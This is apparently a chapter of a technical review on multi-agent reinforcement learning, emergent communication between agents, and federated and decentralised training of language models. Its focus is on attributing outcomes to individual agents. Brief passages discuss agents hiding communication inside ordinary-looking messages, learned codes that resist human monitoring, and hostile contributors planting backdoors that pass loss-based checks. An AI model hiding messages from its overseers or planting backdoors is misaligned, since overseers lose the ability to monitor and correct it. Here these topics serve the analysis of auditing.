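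A monotonic mixer could still rank (1, 1) first by getting other cells wrong, but ordinary training would not favour that solution. With all nine cells weighted equally, the best monotonic fit that ranks (1, 1) first has a total squared error of about 1,460, compared with about 1,146 for a fit that ranks it last.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives: COMA

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) tackle credit assignment more directly. Lyu and colleagues count it among the first methods to use a central critic, a network that evaluates joint actions during training with information that the agents will not have later. COMA rates what agent i did by comparing it with what else the agent might have done, while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

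Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, is an average over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′, weighted by the probability that its policy πᵢ chooses each one given its history hᵢ.

Suppose two agents that are still acting at random play (1, 2) in the climbing game and score −30. Given the column player's action 2, the row player's three options would have scored −30, 7 and 0, an average of −7.67. The row player's credit is the actual score minus this average, or −30 + 7.67 = −22.33. The column player's credit, calculated the same way, is −23.67. When the pair play (1, 1), each gets a credit of 17.33, so COMA does give positive credit to good joint actions when they occur.

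They are too rare to change the outcome. Averaged over a random partner, the row player's credits are −2.89, −2.22 and 5.11 for its three actions, which again favours action 3. Subtracting the baseline can make learning less noisy, but it shifts all three averages by the same amount, so it cannot reverse the direction in which the policy moves.

### A critic that covers the whole team: MADDPG and MAPPO

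Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) gives each agent i a critic Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), whose inputs are the state s and every agent's action. The training program fits this critic to agent i's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then adjusts the agent's policy to raise Qᵢ, holding the other agents' actions fixed. Because each agent has its own critic, the method also works when agents have different or conflicting rewards.

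Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) uses the same clipped update as IPPO, but its critic estimates the value of the whole situation from shared information, while IPPO's critic works from one agent's observations. Comparing the two is therefore a convenient way to test what central information adds, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) uses IPPO as a baseline for MAPPO in this way.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, in expectation, using a central critic instead of separate ones makes no difference to the direction of learning when the critics have the agents' full histories and have learned accurate values. Many researchers had assumed that a central critic would help agents to cooperate, because it removes one source of confusion by taking into account what the other agents did. The central critic can assign 11, −30 and 0 to the three outcomes of the row player's action 1, but the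 row player cannot choose its partner's action, so the policy update averages those numbers. A separate critic for the row player has already learned that average, −6.33, so both critics have the same average effect on the policy.

In their experiments on the climbing game, with 50 runs per method, agents with either type of critic settled on (3, 3), while a single controller choosing both actions always found (1, 1). These agents stopped at a reward of 5, which is a little surprising because Claus and Boutilier's reached 7. A plausible explanation is that the agents with critics had almost stopped trying other actions by the time action 2 became worthwhile.

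Lyu and colleagues also proved that updates from a central critic are at least as noisy as those from separate critics. In their example, two agents make breakfast, and cereal earns a reward of 3 with milk but 0 with vodka. If the partner picks milk or vodka at random, the separate critic gives cereal a steady value of 1.5, while the central critic's value is 3 or 0 depending on the drink. In practice, a central critic often learns accurate values more easily, which has to be weighed against the extra noise. When agents observe only part of the world, a critic that uses the true state but not the agents' histories can also bias the updates.

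The theorem concerns the usual way of using a central critic, and other designs can do better. In *ACPO*, Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026) tested training methods on a game that pays 5, 10 or 20 when two agents both choose the first, second or third action, and −20 when their choices differ. If both agents start by choosing the first action 60% of the time and split the rest evenly, the three actions have expected payoffs of −5, −14 and −12. Training in the style of MAPPO and a method that updates the agents in turn both got stuck at the payoff of 5.

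Their own method, agent-chained policy optimisation, treats the simultaneous decision as a sequence. The second agent's policy takes the first agent's action probabilities as an input, and the first agent's critic learns from the second agent's critic. The first agent's estimate of the value of shifting towards the third action therefore includes its partner's likely response. The agents send no messages, because each can calculate the earlier agents' probabilities from copies of their policies. When agents observe only part of the state, they have to approximate these probabilities. The method reached the payoff of 20. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that it finds the best joint policy when the agents observe the full state and the problem is small enough to store in tables. In larger simulations of warehouse robots, StarCraft battles and jointed robot bodies, it beat strong existing methods,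 and its lead grew with the number of agents.

### When independent learning is good enough

Researchers have compared the two approaches since the early 1990s, when Ming Tan tested separate and cooperating learners on simulated hunters chasing prey. After COMA and MADDPG appeared in 2017 and 2018, central critics became almost the default. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO could compete with joint training methods on StarCraft battles, a standard test for those methods. By 2024, Lyu and colleagues had compared different critics on a wide range of common benchmarks and found no significant difference in performance on most.

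Results from 2026 are similar and make the exceptions clearer. In *TABX* (2026), a simulator of small battles, IPPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, and IPPO did better in three of them. However, QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) covers agents whose interests only partly agree. Independent learning matched or beat joint training in tasks that rewarded lasting reciprocity, while joint training did better in tasks that depended on coordination or on preventing free-riding. The paper suggests that joint training disrupts reciprocal habits that separate learners build gradually from their own rewards. The results fit that explanation but do not test it separately from others.

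The benchmarks may make independent learning look better than it is. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO agents on 37 popular scenarios, with and without memory. Memory should help when a task requires agents to infer what they cannot observe, but it reliably helped in only 16 scenarios. In the others, reacting to the current observation was usually enough to reach the level of performance these methods achieved. If two training methods tie on such a task, that is only weak evidence that they would tie on harder ones, in which agents have to combine private information over time.

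Joint training can help more on tasks of that kind. In the Hallway task, agents must reach a goal at the same moment without observing one another. Wojtala and colleagues trained agents that shared their internal representations of past observations, while training copies to imitate them using only local observations. The copies succeeded almost 100% of the time without communicating. Wojtala and colleagues know of no earlier method that solved the task without letting agents communicate while acting.

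High scores do not necessarily come from coordination, though. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) measured scores and coordination separately, using two simulated predators hunting two prey on a grid. They compared independent Q-learning with a central version that kept a value for each of the pair's 25 joint actions, and they committed to their main predictions before measuring coordination. One test was whether two trained predators caught more prey together than each one's record with a random partner would suggest.

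The central learners performed worse and coordinated no more than the independent ones. Each central agent rated its own moves by averaging over its partner's possible moves, much as Claus and Boutilier's joint action learners had done. When both predators instead took the best joint action, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on a 5×5 grid, provided the agents could not tire. On an 8×8 grid this made no difference, because in most cases the predators had never tried the best joint action. A single predator could catch the prey, so the results may not carry over to tasks that require teamwork.

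Atif and colleagues also found that many actions on the larger grid had equal estimated values, and that the winning method depended on whether the program broke ties at random or by a fixed default. A fixed rule that all agents share is a convention, even if the programmer never thought of it as one. Reward design can also affect comparisons between methods. *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, gives individual agents a small bonus for supporting others under IPPO and MAPPO, but gives QMIX a shared team bonus. Its results therefore compare combinations of algorithm and reward, as the paper acknowledges.

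None of this shows that either approach is better in general. Independent learning is often enough when agents can do well by responding to what they currently observe. The case for joint training is stronger when success depends on choices agents make at the same time or on information spread among them, but only if the method lets agents act on what the training program has learned about their joint actions.

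### Leaders that nobody appointed

Joint training can also produce a division of influence that the designers did not specify. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, used MADDPG to train three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. The reward function favoured moving the box closer, pushing it and reaching the target, and penalised collisions and leaving the area, but it did not assign roles to the agents.

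After training, the researchers measured how sensitive each agent's action was to small changes in the observed state of each other agent. They then gave every agent a score:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ ( |∂πⱼ/∂Oᵢ| − |∂πᵢ/∂Oⱼ| )

Here Oᵢ is the information about agent i that the agents observe, and the sum runs over the other agents j. An agent scores highly if the other agents' actions depend strongly on it and its own actions depend little on them. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the agent with the highest score the leader.

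When the target was at the top left, the agent that started directly behind the box led for the first 12 steps, while the group pushed straight ahead. The agent that started on the right led from step 12 to step 37, while the group steered the box between two obstacles, and then the first agent led again. When the researchers moved the target to the top right, the agent on the left led the middle phase instead.

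Leadership also depended on chance. The researchers repeated the training with six random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters. With the target at the top left, the central agent led throughout in three of the six runs, and the leader changed in the other three. Both patterns also appeared in the other two layouts. An engineer who trained the team only once, however closely they studied it, could easily conclude that the task required a pattern of leadership that was due to the seed.

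The term "hierarchy" overstates what the study measured. The agents' three scores always add up to zero, and the method reports a hierarchy whenever one score is higher than another. Almost any set of networks, even untrained ones, would meet that test. The more informative finding is that the ranking followed the phases of the task and changed with the target and the seed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the changes in leadership partly to the agents' "effort", meaning learning. But training had finished before the researchers recorded these runs, so a change of leader during a run must come from the agents' new positions. A high score shows only that small changes in one agent's state would alter the others' actions. To find out how much the result depended on the leader, the researchers would have to intervene, for instance by moving or disabling it.

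### Why training credit does not explain a later event

Credit assignment produces numbers that look like measures of responsibility. VDN gives each agent a share of the team's value, and COMA compares what an agent did with what it could have done. An investigator with access to the training records might be tempted to use these numbers to decide who was responsible.

VDN's shares are partly arbitrary. Adding 100 to every value of the row player and subtracting 100 from every value of the column player changes neither the sums, the agents' choices nor the training error. The size of an agent's share therefore does not show how much that agent contributed. Only the differences between the values of an agent's own actions matter, and in the climbing game even those lead the agents away from the best joint action.

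COMA's credits come closer to a causal test, but they do not divide an outcome between agents. When random play led to (1, 2) and a loss of 30, the credits were −22.33 and −23.67, which add up to −46. The team's payoff was only 26.56 below the average of −3.44. The method does not require the credits to add up to this difference, because it uses them to set the direction of each policy's update. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a total exactly, and researchers use them to explain outcomes after the fact.

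Credits can also go out of date. Each one describes an action taken alongside the partners the agent had at that point in training, and it usually relies on a critic's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. By the time something goes wrong, those partners may have learned new habits or been replaced by agents from a different company. The critic may also be gone, since the agents do not need it to act and developers can discard it after training.

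Suppose two agents have settled on (2, 2) and reliably earn 7. The column player's owner then installs a new version that picks action 1, and both agents lose 30 in the next round. Action 2 has a high value throughout the row player's training records, which was correct for the old partner. If the column player had stuck to action 2, the pair would have earned 7. If the row player had picked action 1, they would have earned 11. Both choices pass the simple counterfactual test, although only the column player changed. To explain the loss, an investigator needs to know when the update happened and whether anyone told the row player's owner about it, and neither fact appears in the training credits.

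## Coordination through messages and shared surroundings

The agents in the climbing game had no way to announce a change of plan. A message can help, but only if another agent has learned to respond to it. The two rescuers from earlier averaged 2.8 points when each followed a private signal that was right 80% of the time. Now suppose one of them can send a radio beep before they choose a door. The sender beeps after a "left" signal and stays silent after a "right" one, and both go to the door the sender's signal indicates. They now find the victim 80% of the time and never split up, so their average rises to 8 − 2 = 6.

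A code in which a beep means "left" works just as well as one in which it means "right". Agents that learn to communicate settle on one code during training, because the reward rises when one agent's messages depend on what it has observed and another agent acts on those messages.

### How a message acquires a meaning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a message is an extra output of one agent's policy and an extra input to another's. It has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways to train agents to communicate like this. The simpler one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message like any other action, and the agent learns by trial and error to estimate the value of each possible message.

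Learning to communicate is difficult because sending and listening are useful only together. Foerster and colleagues give an example in which two agents each observe a random bit. The first sends one bit to the second, which then picks one of two actions. The reward for that action is +1 or −1, depending on both observed bits. Until the agents share a code, every message and action has an average reward of 0, so neither agent has a reason to change what it does.

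Their second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender better feedback. During training, it replaces the message with a direct numerical connection between the two networks. The training program can then work out how a slightly different message m would have changed the receiver's error L, and adjust the sender's parameters θ accordingly:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

In the two-bit example, this gradient depends on what the receiver observed and did, so the updates no longer cancel out.

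After training, the agents can send only bits, so each number becomes 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The training program prepares the agents for this by adding random noise to their messages. The noise makes intermediate values unreliable, which pushes the sender towards two clearly separate values.

In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four bits, one per step. RIAL failed to learn the task. The DIAL agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, which Foerster and colleagues decoded from a sample of 1,000 episodes.

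Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let agents exchange whole lists of numbers, both in training and afterwards. In their system, CommNet, each agent j has an internal state hⱼ and receives the average of the other agents' states:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ hₖ

where J is the number of agents. A network combines cⱼ with hⱼ to produce a new state, and the agents may repeat the exchange before they act.

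In one game, the program drew five agents from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers. CommNet agents trained by reward pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents that could not communicate. Random choice would have reached 67%, so the comparison group was weak. In a simulated traffic junction, communication cut the share of runs with a collision from 9.4% to 1.6% for the best type of network. Most of the messages were close to zero, which suggests that the cars only occasionally sent a distinctive message.

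As with networked agents, the average does not show what each agent contributed, so an investigator would also need a log of the numbers each agent sent.

### Attention, efficiency and lost messages

Attention lets a receiver weight some messages more heavily than others. In TarMAC, a method that Wittner describes, each sender attaches a key to its message, and each receiver forms a query that represents what is relevant to it. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, use a variant called MARC. The weight that agent i gives to agent j, and the combined message that results, are

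αᵢⱼ = exp(φ qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₓ exp(φ qᵢ·kₓ)  and  mᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ the key, vⱼ the content and φ a scaling factor. If two senders have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. These weights are easy to log, but a high one shows only that the content entered the receiver's calculation. The receiver might have acted the same way without it.

To make the messages more informative, Pina and colleagues also train them to help predict what the agents will observe next. They tested the method on simulated predators that had to hunt in pairs and lost points for attacking alone. When the penalty was high, agents without communication failed, while those using MARC or CommNet succeeded. In other tasks, MARC agents still learned with compressed messages, although they did worse as the compression increased.

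A team can send shorter or fewer messages without performing worse. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) added two penalties to the training objective, one for messages with high entropy (roughly, information spread thinly over many numbers) and one for agents that send similar messages. In a traffic junction task with five cars and one exchange of messages per decision, the penalties raised CommNet's success rate from 72% to 99%. Without them, CommNet needed two exchanges to do as well. All five methods tested improved, but only on this one small task.

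Real radio links also lose messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) reviews earlier remedies, including dropping messages at random during training and storing old ones for reuse. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a module called Herald to agents that have already learned to communicate over a perfect link. Herald predicts each missing message from earlier messages and from those sent by other teammates. In StarCraft battles with 90% of messages lost, the team kept 92.1% of its normal win rate.

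At that loss rate, a gap lasts ten steps on average, and a receiver acts mostly on its own predictions of what its teammates would have sent. A log of sent messages would therefore be a poor guide to what the receiver acted on, and an investigator would also need the predictions.

### Why people struggle to read learned codes

The reward depends on whether the other agents can use a code, not on whether people can read it. Four symbols can be matched one-to-one with four situations in 24 equally good ways, and chance in training can decide which one the agents adopt. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that agents often develop compressed, sparse codes because these are efficient, which makes the system harder for people to debug and monitor.

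*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, a 2026 study, roughly measured the problem by training a classifier to identify an agent's situation from the symbols it sent. The classifier was right 58% of the time for a learned code, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for a code that people had designed. The learned symbols carried information about the situation but did not match the researchers' categories.

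Agents can coordinate perfectly without sharing a code. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied a signalling game in which the sender observes a state and the receiver picks an action. Both get a reward if the action suits the state, but the receiver doesn't see the state and the sender doesn't see the action. Suppose Ann uses the signal "ba" for state 1, Bob uses it for state 2 when he is the sender, and each responds correctly to the other. They always get the reward, although each would misread their own signal.

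Pairs with such mismatched codes could not learn to coordinate reliably with a newcomer. Groups of three or more always developed a shared code if every member interacted with every other. A dictionary compiled from one agent's messages may therefore be wrong for its partner's messages, even if the two have worked together flawlessly.

Researchers are trying to make the codes easier to read. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents a method for finding rules that link messages to their meanings, and tests it on a simple game with two agents. Wittner describes another approach, in which an added training signal pulls the messages towards natural language.

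### Sending information and acting on it

Decoding the agents' messages would still not show that the messages affect behaviour. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, from positive listening, in which a message changes another agent's behaviour.

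Suppose a corridor robot passes on the left half of the time and turns on a lamp exactly when it is about to do so. A common measure of signalling is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its next action a:

Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a)p(m))]

Only two combinations occur, lamp on with left and lamp off with right, each with probability ½. The sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, the most possible with two actions. The first robot is signalling, but the second steers by the first one's position and ignores the lamp. If a researcher switches the lamp on and off at random, the second robot behaves exactly as before.

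Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents. Two agents played games with new payoffs every round and could exchange messages before acting. One agent's messages clearly predicted its next action, so the agents seemed to be communicating. The researchers then changed the messages and measured how the other agent responded, an effect they call the causal influence of communication. The effect was negligible in 89% of test games with two actions per agent and in 99.9% of those with eight.

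They also trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery. The signalling score barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.198, so usefulness to the receivers could not explain why the messages had become informative. They were informative because the network used the same internal layers to choose actions and messages. Those layers had learned to separate situations by the best action, and the messages reflected that separation. When the researchers gave messages their own network, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers had little to gain from the messages anyway, because they could see the payoffs and predict the other agent's action about as well from those.

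Agents can also communicate without a correlation between one agent's messages and the other's actions. One agent might always announce its action truthfully while the other picks the best response, which depends on that round's payoffs. Over many rounds, the second agent may take each action equally often after either message, even though it uses every message to choose. Statistical tests for coordination face similar problems.

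Cutting the channel is not a reliable test either, since a neural network may fail simply because its input has become unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the messages and measuring how behaviour changes. Their version measures only the effect on the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that matters ten steps later. The method is especially useful to investigators because they don't need to know what the messages mean. This also helps with hidden communication, in which agents pass information through messages or actions that appear to serve another purpose.

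### Marks left in the environment

Agents can also coordinate by reacting to changes others have made to their surroundings. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this stigmergy in 1959, and used it to explain how termites build nests. When one termite deposits material, the deposit attracts termites to add more.

In one riddle, prisoners can communicate only through a light switch, so their messages are changes to their shared surroundings. Each day, a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to the room with the switch. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited. In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), agents began to do better than a comparison group with a disabled switch after about 3,500 training episodes, which shows when they began to communicate. In a version with three prisoners, agents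 trained with DIAL learned to use the switch from the third day to record whether one or two of them had visited.

A mark can remain long after the agent that made it has left, and it does not have to be addressed to anyone. Wittner notes that such marks are often ambiguous, and that an agent must learn to tell a deliberate signal from a side effect of ordinary work. Marks can also be written text, as on the message board that OpenAI's agents built in the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

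### The pressure-field study

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, applied stigmergy to language-model agents that scheduled meetings. The agents sent each other no messages. They edited a shared timetable of 20 two-hour blocks, and a program gave each block a "pressure" score for its faults:

pressure = gaps + 2 × double-bookings + 0.5 × unevenness in room use

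At each step, agents proposed changes to blocks with high pressure. The program tested the proposals on copies of the timetable and applied only those that lowered the pressure. Successful changes became examples in later prompts, and a block's record of success faded over time so that agents would reconsider the block.

Each block's score depends only on its own contents, so any change that improves one block also lowers the total pressure. Rodriguez proves that this total must fall below a set threshold within a limited number of steps. The proof assumes that agents keep finding improvements, which small language models often failed to do in practice.

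The study compared five methods over 270 trials each, all using the same small models. A trial succeeded if, within 50 steps, every meeting had a place and there were no double-bookings.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% |
| Conversation between agents | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Hierarchical control | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
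| Fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Random order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Rodriguez concludes that implicit coordination can outperform explicit coordination on tasks like this, but the results are weaker evidence for that than they look. On easy problems, one agent succeeded in 83.3% of trials, two in 93.3% and four in 83.3%. Since one agent did as well as four, coordination between agents cannot explain much of the success.

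The methods also differed in how much they could try at each step. The pressure-field system worked on several blocks at once, while the hierarchical one made a single attempt, always on the worst block. It got stuck on that block, and two-thirds of its runs never changed the timetable. Rodriguez argues that this bottleneck is inherent in central control, but a manager could surely move on to another block after a failed attempt. The pressure-field system also used nearly four times as much text per trial as the conversation system, although slightly less per solved problem. The study does show that testing many small changes and keeping the good ones worked well for this task.

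The design makes attribution harder. Rodriguez observes that several agents may change the same block independently, "with no record of which agent 'owned' the outcome", and proposes logging which agent suggested each change, the pressure at the time and how the change performed in testing.

Such a log would show which agent made each edit, but a bad result may come from a series of edits that each passed the test. Suppose three agents gradually fill a worker's Tuesday with back-to-back meetings. Each edit closes a gap and creates no double-booking, so the program accepts it. The log would list all three agents, but the fault lies in the scoring rule, which a person wrote and which gives no weight to breaks.

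## Training one model across many owners

When many owners train a model together, they all edit the same parameters, just as the scheduling agents all edited one timetable. The final parameter values include no record of who changed what.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people may not want to upload, such as the photos and messages on their phones. Each phone is a client that keeps its own data, and a central server coordinates the training. In each round of their algorithm, federated averaging, the server sends the current parameters to a random selection of clients. Each selected client k trains on its own data for a while and returns its version of the parameters, wₖ. The server then takes a weighted mean:

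w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where nₖ is the number of training examples that client k has and n is the total for the selected clients. If a clinic with 100 patient records returns the value 2 for some parameter and a hospital with 300 records returns 6, the new value is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 6 = 5.

Because clients take many gradient steps between exchanges, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that exchanges results after every step. Whether averaging two neural networks produces a good model can depend on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same ones. Federated averaging benefits from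 this because every client starts each round from the same model.

McMahan and colleagues point out that the server doesn't need to know where an update came from, and has no reason to keep it after applying it. This helps protect privacy, but it also means that a system running exactly as designed can leave an investigator with only a series of averages.

### Gossip training

Gossip training does without the server. In the version that Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed, each computer, or node, holds its own copy xᵢ of the parameters. At every step it averages its copy with those of its neighbours and takes a gradient step on its own data:

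xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ − γ∇Fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j's copy, and it is zero if the two nodes have no link. Fᵢ is the error on a sample of node i's data, and γ is the step size. The weights are symmetric and add up to 1 for each node, so averaging alone never changes the mean of all the copies.

This example omits the gradient step to show what the averaging does. Three nodes in a line hold the values 0, 3 and 9 for one parameter. Each node gives a weight of ⅓ to each neighbour's value and the remaining weight to its own. The first node moves to ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 3 = 1, the middle one to (0 + 3 + 9) / 3 = 4, and the last to ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 9 = 7.

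| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The nodes would also have reached 4 from starting values of 12, 0 and 0, so nobody can infer each node's starting value from the result alone. The messages contain more information. Node 1 receives a 3 from the middle node and then a 4. If it has the averaging weights, it can solve (0 + 3 + x) / 3 = 4 and find that node 3 started with 9. In real training, however, the middle node also takes gradient steps, so node 1 cannot determine whether a change came from the middle node's data or from node 3.

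Lian and colleagues proved that gossip training, in which each node exchanges data only with its neighbours, can converge about as fast per step as training with a central server. On slow networks it ran up to ten times faster than central training. The proof assumes a connected network and limits on how much the nodes' data differ. It also applies only after a number of steps that, other things being equal, grows with the fifth power of the number of nodes. For convex problems, which are simpler, *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that the guarantees for earlier methods were still clearly worse than those for central training, even on well-connected networks.

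### Hiding the updates

An update can leak the data it was computed from. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a simple model takes a list of the words in a text as its input, and the non-zero entries in a client's update can show exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A adds 7 and B subtracts it; C adds 3 and A subtracts it; B adds 4 and C subtracts it. The server receives 6, 2 and −2. It can't learn anything useful about any one client from these numbers, but they add up to 6, the correct total.

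If C's update was faulty, the server may detect that the total looks wrong, but it cannot identify C as the cause. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes this as a tension between privacy and the visibility that a server needs to filter out bad updates. Anonymous participation makes attribution harder. *VeilFL* (2026) explains that a service that rejects several anonymous submissions cannot tell whether several clients each made one mistake or one client tried repeatedly.

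### What robust averaging can guarantee

A plain average puts no limit on any client's influence. If nine clients send 1 and a tenth sends 101, the mean is 11, whether the tenth client is hostile or has a software bug. A hostile client can make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Backdoors are harder to notice because the model otherwise works normally.

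Robust averaging limits this influence. The simplest method takes the median, which is 1 in the example above. Multi-Krum averages only the updates that are close to many others. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes an extra step, nearest neighbour mixing, which first blends each update with the ones most similar to it.

The guarantees for such methods usually assume that hostile contributors make up less than a fixed share of the total, always below half. The result then stays within a bounded distance of the honest contributors' average, and the bound depends on the hostile share and on how much the honest updates differ. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that if the honest updates were all identical, any client that deviated would stand out and the server could exclude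 it.

Honest clients with different data send different updates, though. Suppose five clinics send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. If the fifth is hostile, the right answer is 0. If it is honest and treats unusual patients, the right answer is the average, 2. A rule for combining the updates receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 1 in one of them. The median, for example, would return 0 and ignore the fifth clinic's patients. An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar ambiguity to prove that some error can remain whatever training method people use.

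Robust methods are also difficult to combine with secure aggregation. Finding an update's nearest neighbours requires comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Auditing contributors

Some designs recover part of the lost evidence. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds signed evidence of which clients the server included in a total. This evidence can help settle disputes about who took part, but not about what each client sent. *VeilFL* ties accountability data to the hidden credential behind each anonymous submission, and does not open submissions that pass its check.

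Other methods search for the source of a problem by comparing totals for different groups of clients, much as laboratories pool blood samples. For example, nine clients can be arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, with only the total for each row and column inspected. If one row and one column look wrong, the client where they cross is the suspect. Two bad clients in different rows and columns would implicate four clients, so the method works best when few clients misbehave. FedGT applies this kind of group testing to federated learning.

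*FedAttr* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a server must determine which clients trained a language model on watermarked documents in breach of a licence. The server can see only total updates for groups above a minimum size. This minimum does not protect privacy by itself, because a server that obtains the totals for ten clients and for nine of them can subtract to recover the tenth client's update. Comparisons that identify a client more precisely also reveal more about it.

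When the updates are visible, there are more direct ways to estimate how much each one contributes. One is to compute Shapley values. Another, which takes less computation, is to apply an update and measure whether the model improves.

### Language models trained over the internet

Organisations have used these ideas to train language models on computers that strangers own. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 nodes at once, all run by operators the organisers had approved. Pluralis Research's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports a later run, open to the public, in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors (GPUs) helped to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Three runs with results from 2026 let outsiders take part and checked their contributions in very different ways.

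**Covenant-72B** is the largest of the three. Covenant AI ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end GPUs. In each round, participants trained their own copies of the model for 30 steps and uploaded a heavily compressed record of the change. A validator program then tested a sample of these updates by measuring the model's loss, or error in predicting text, before and after applying each one.

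Each participant had an assigned portion of the data. If an update improved the loss more on other data than on that portion, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own. The validator combined the scores with simpler checks and chose at most 20 updates per round. The program also rescaled unusually large updates so that none could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 of their updates went into the model.

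Such a test measures whether an update helps on ordinary text. An update that did so and also planted a backdoor could pass.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant IDs. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change owner, but it would be an overcount if some operators held several IDs. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

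**Pluralis-8B** used much smaller machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided its 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held only one. Contributors could work on the five middle stages, where their machines received intermediate numbers instead of text. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of its parameters every 20 steps. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, about 60 at a time, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised run over the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps, the only part compared.

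The network checked machines mainly on admission, when a service tested each one's hardware and connection, verified that it was running the official software and recorded its identity. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator could not then directly confirm that an admitted machine was doing its assigned work, and relied on what the machines reported. The network's shared directory kept no history, so a machine that left disappeared from it once its entries expired. Only the operator's regular snapshots recorded which machines had taken part, and even a complete record would not show how a given machine had changed the model.

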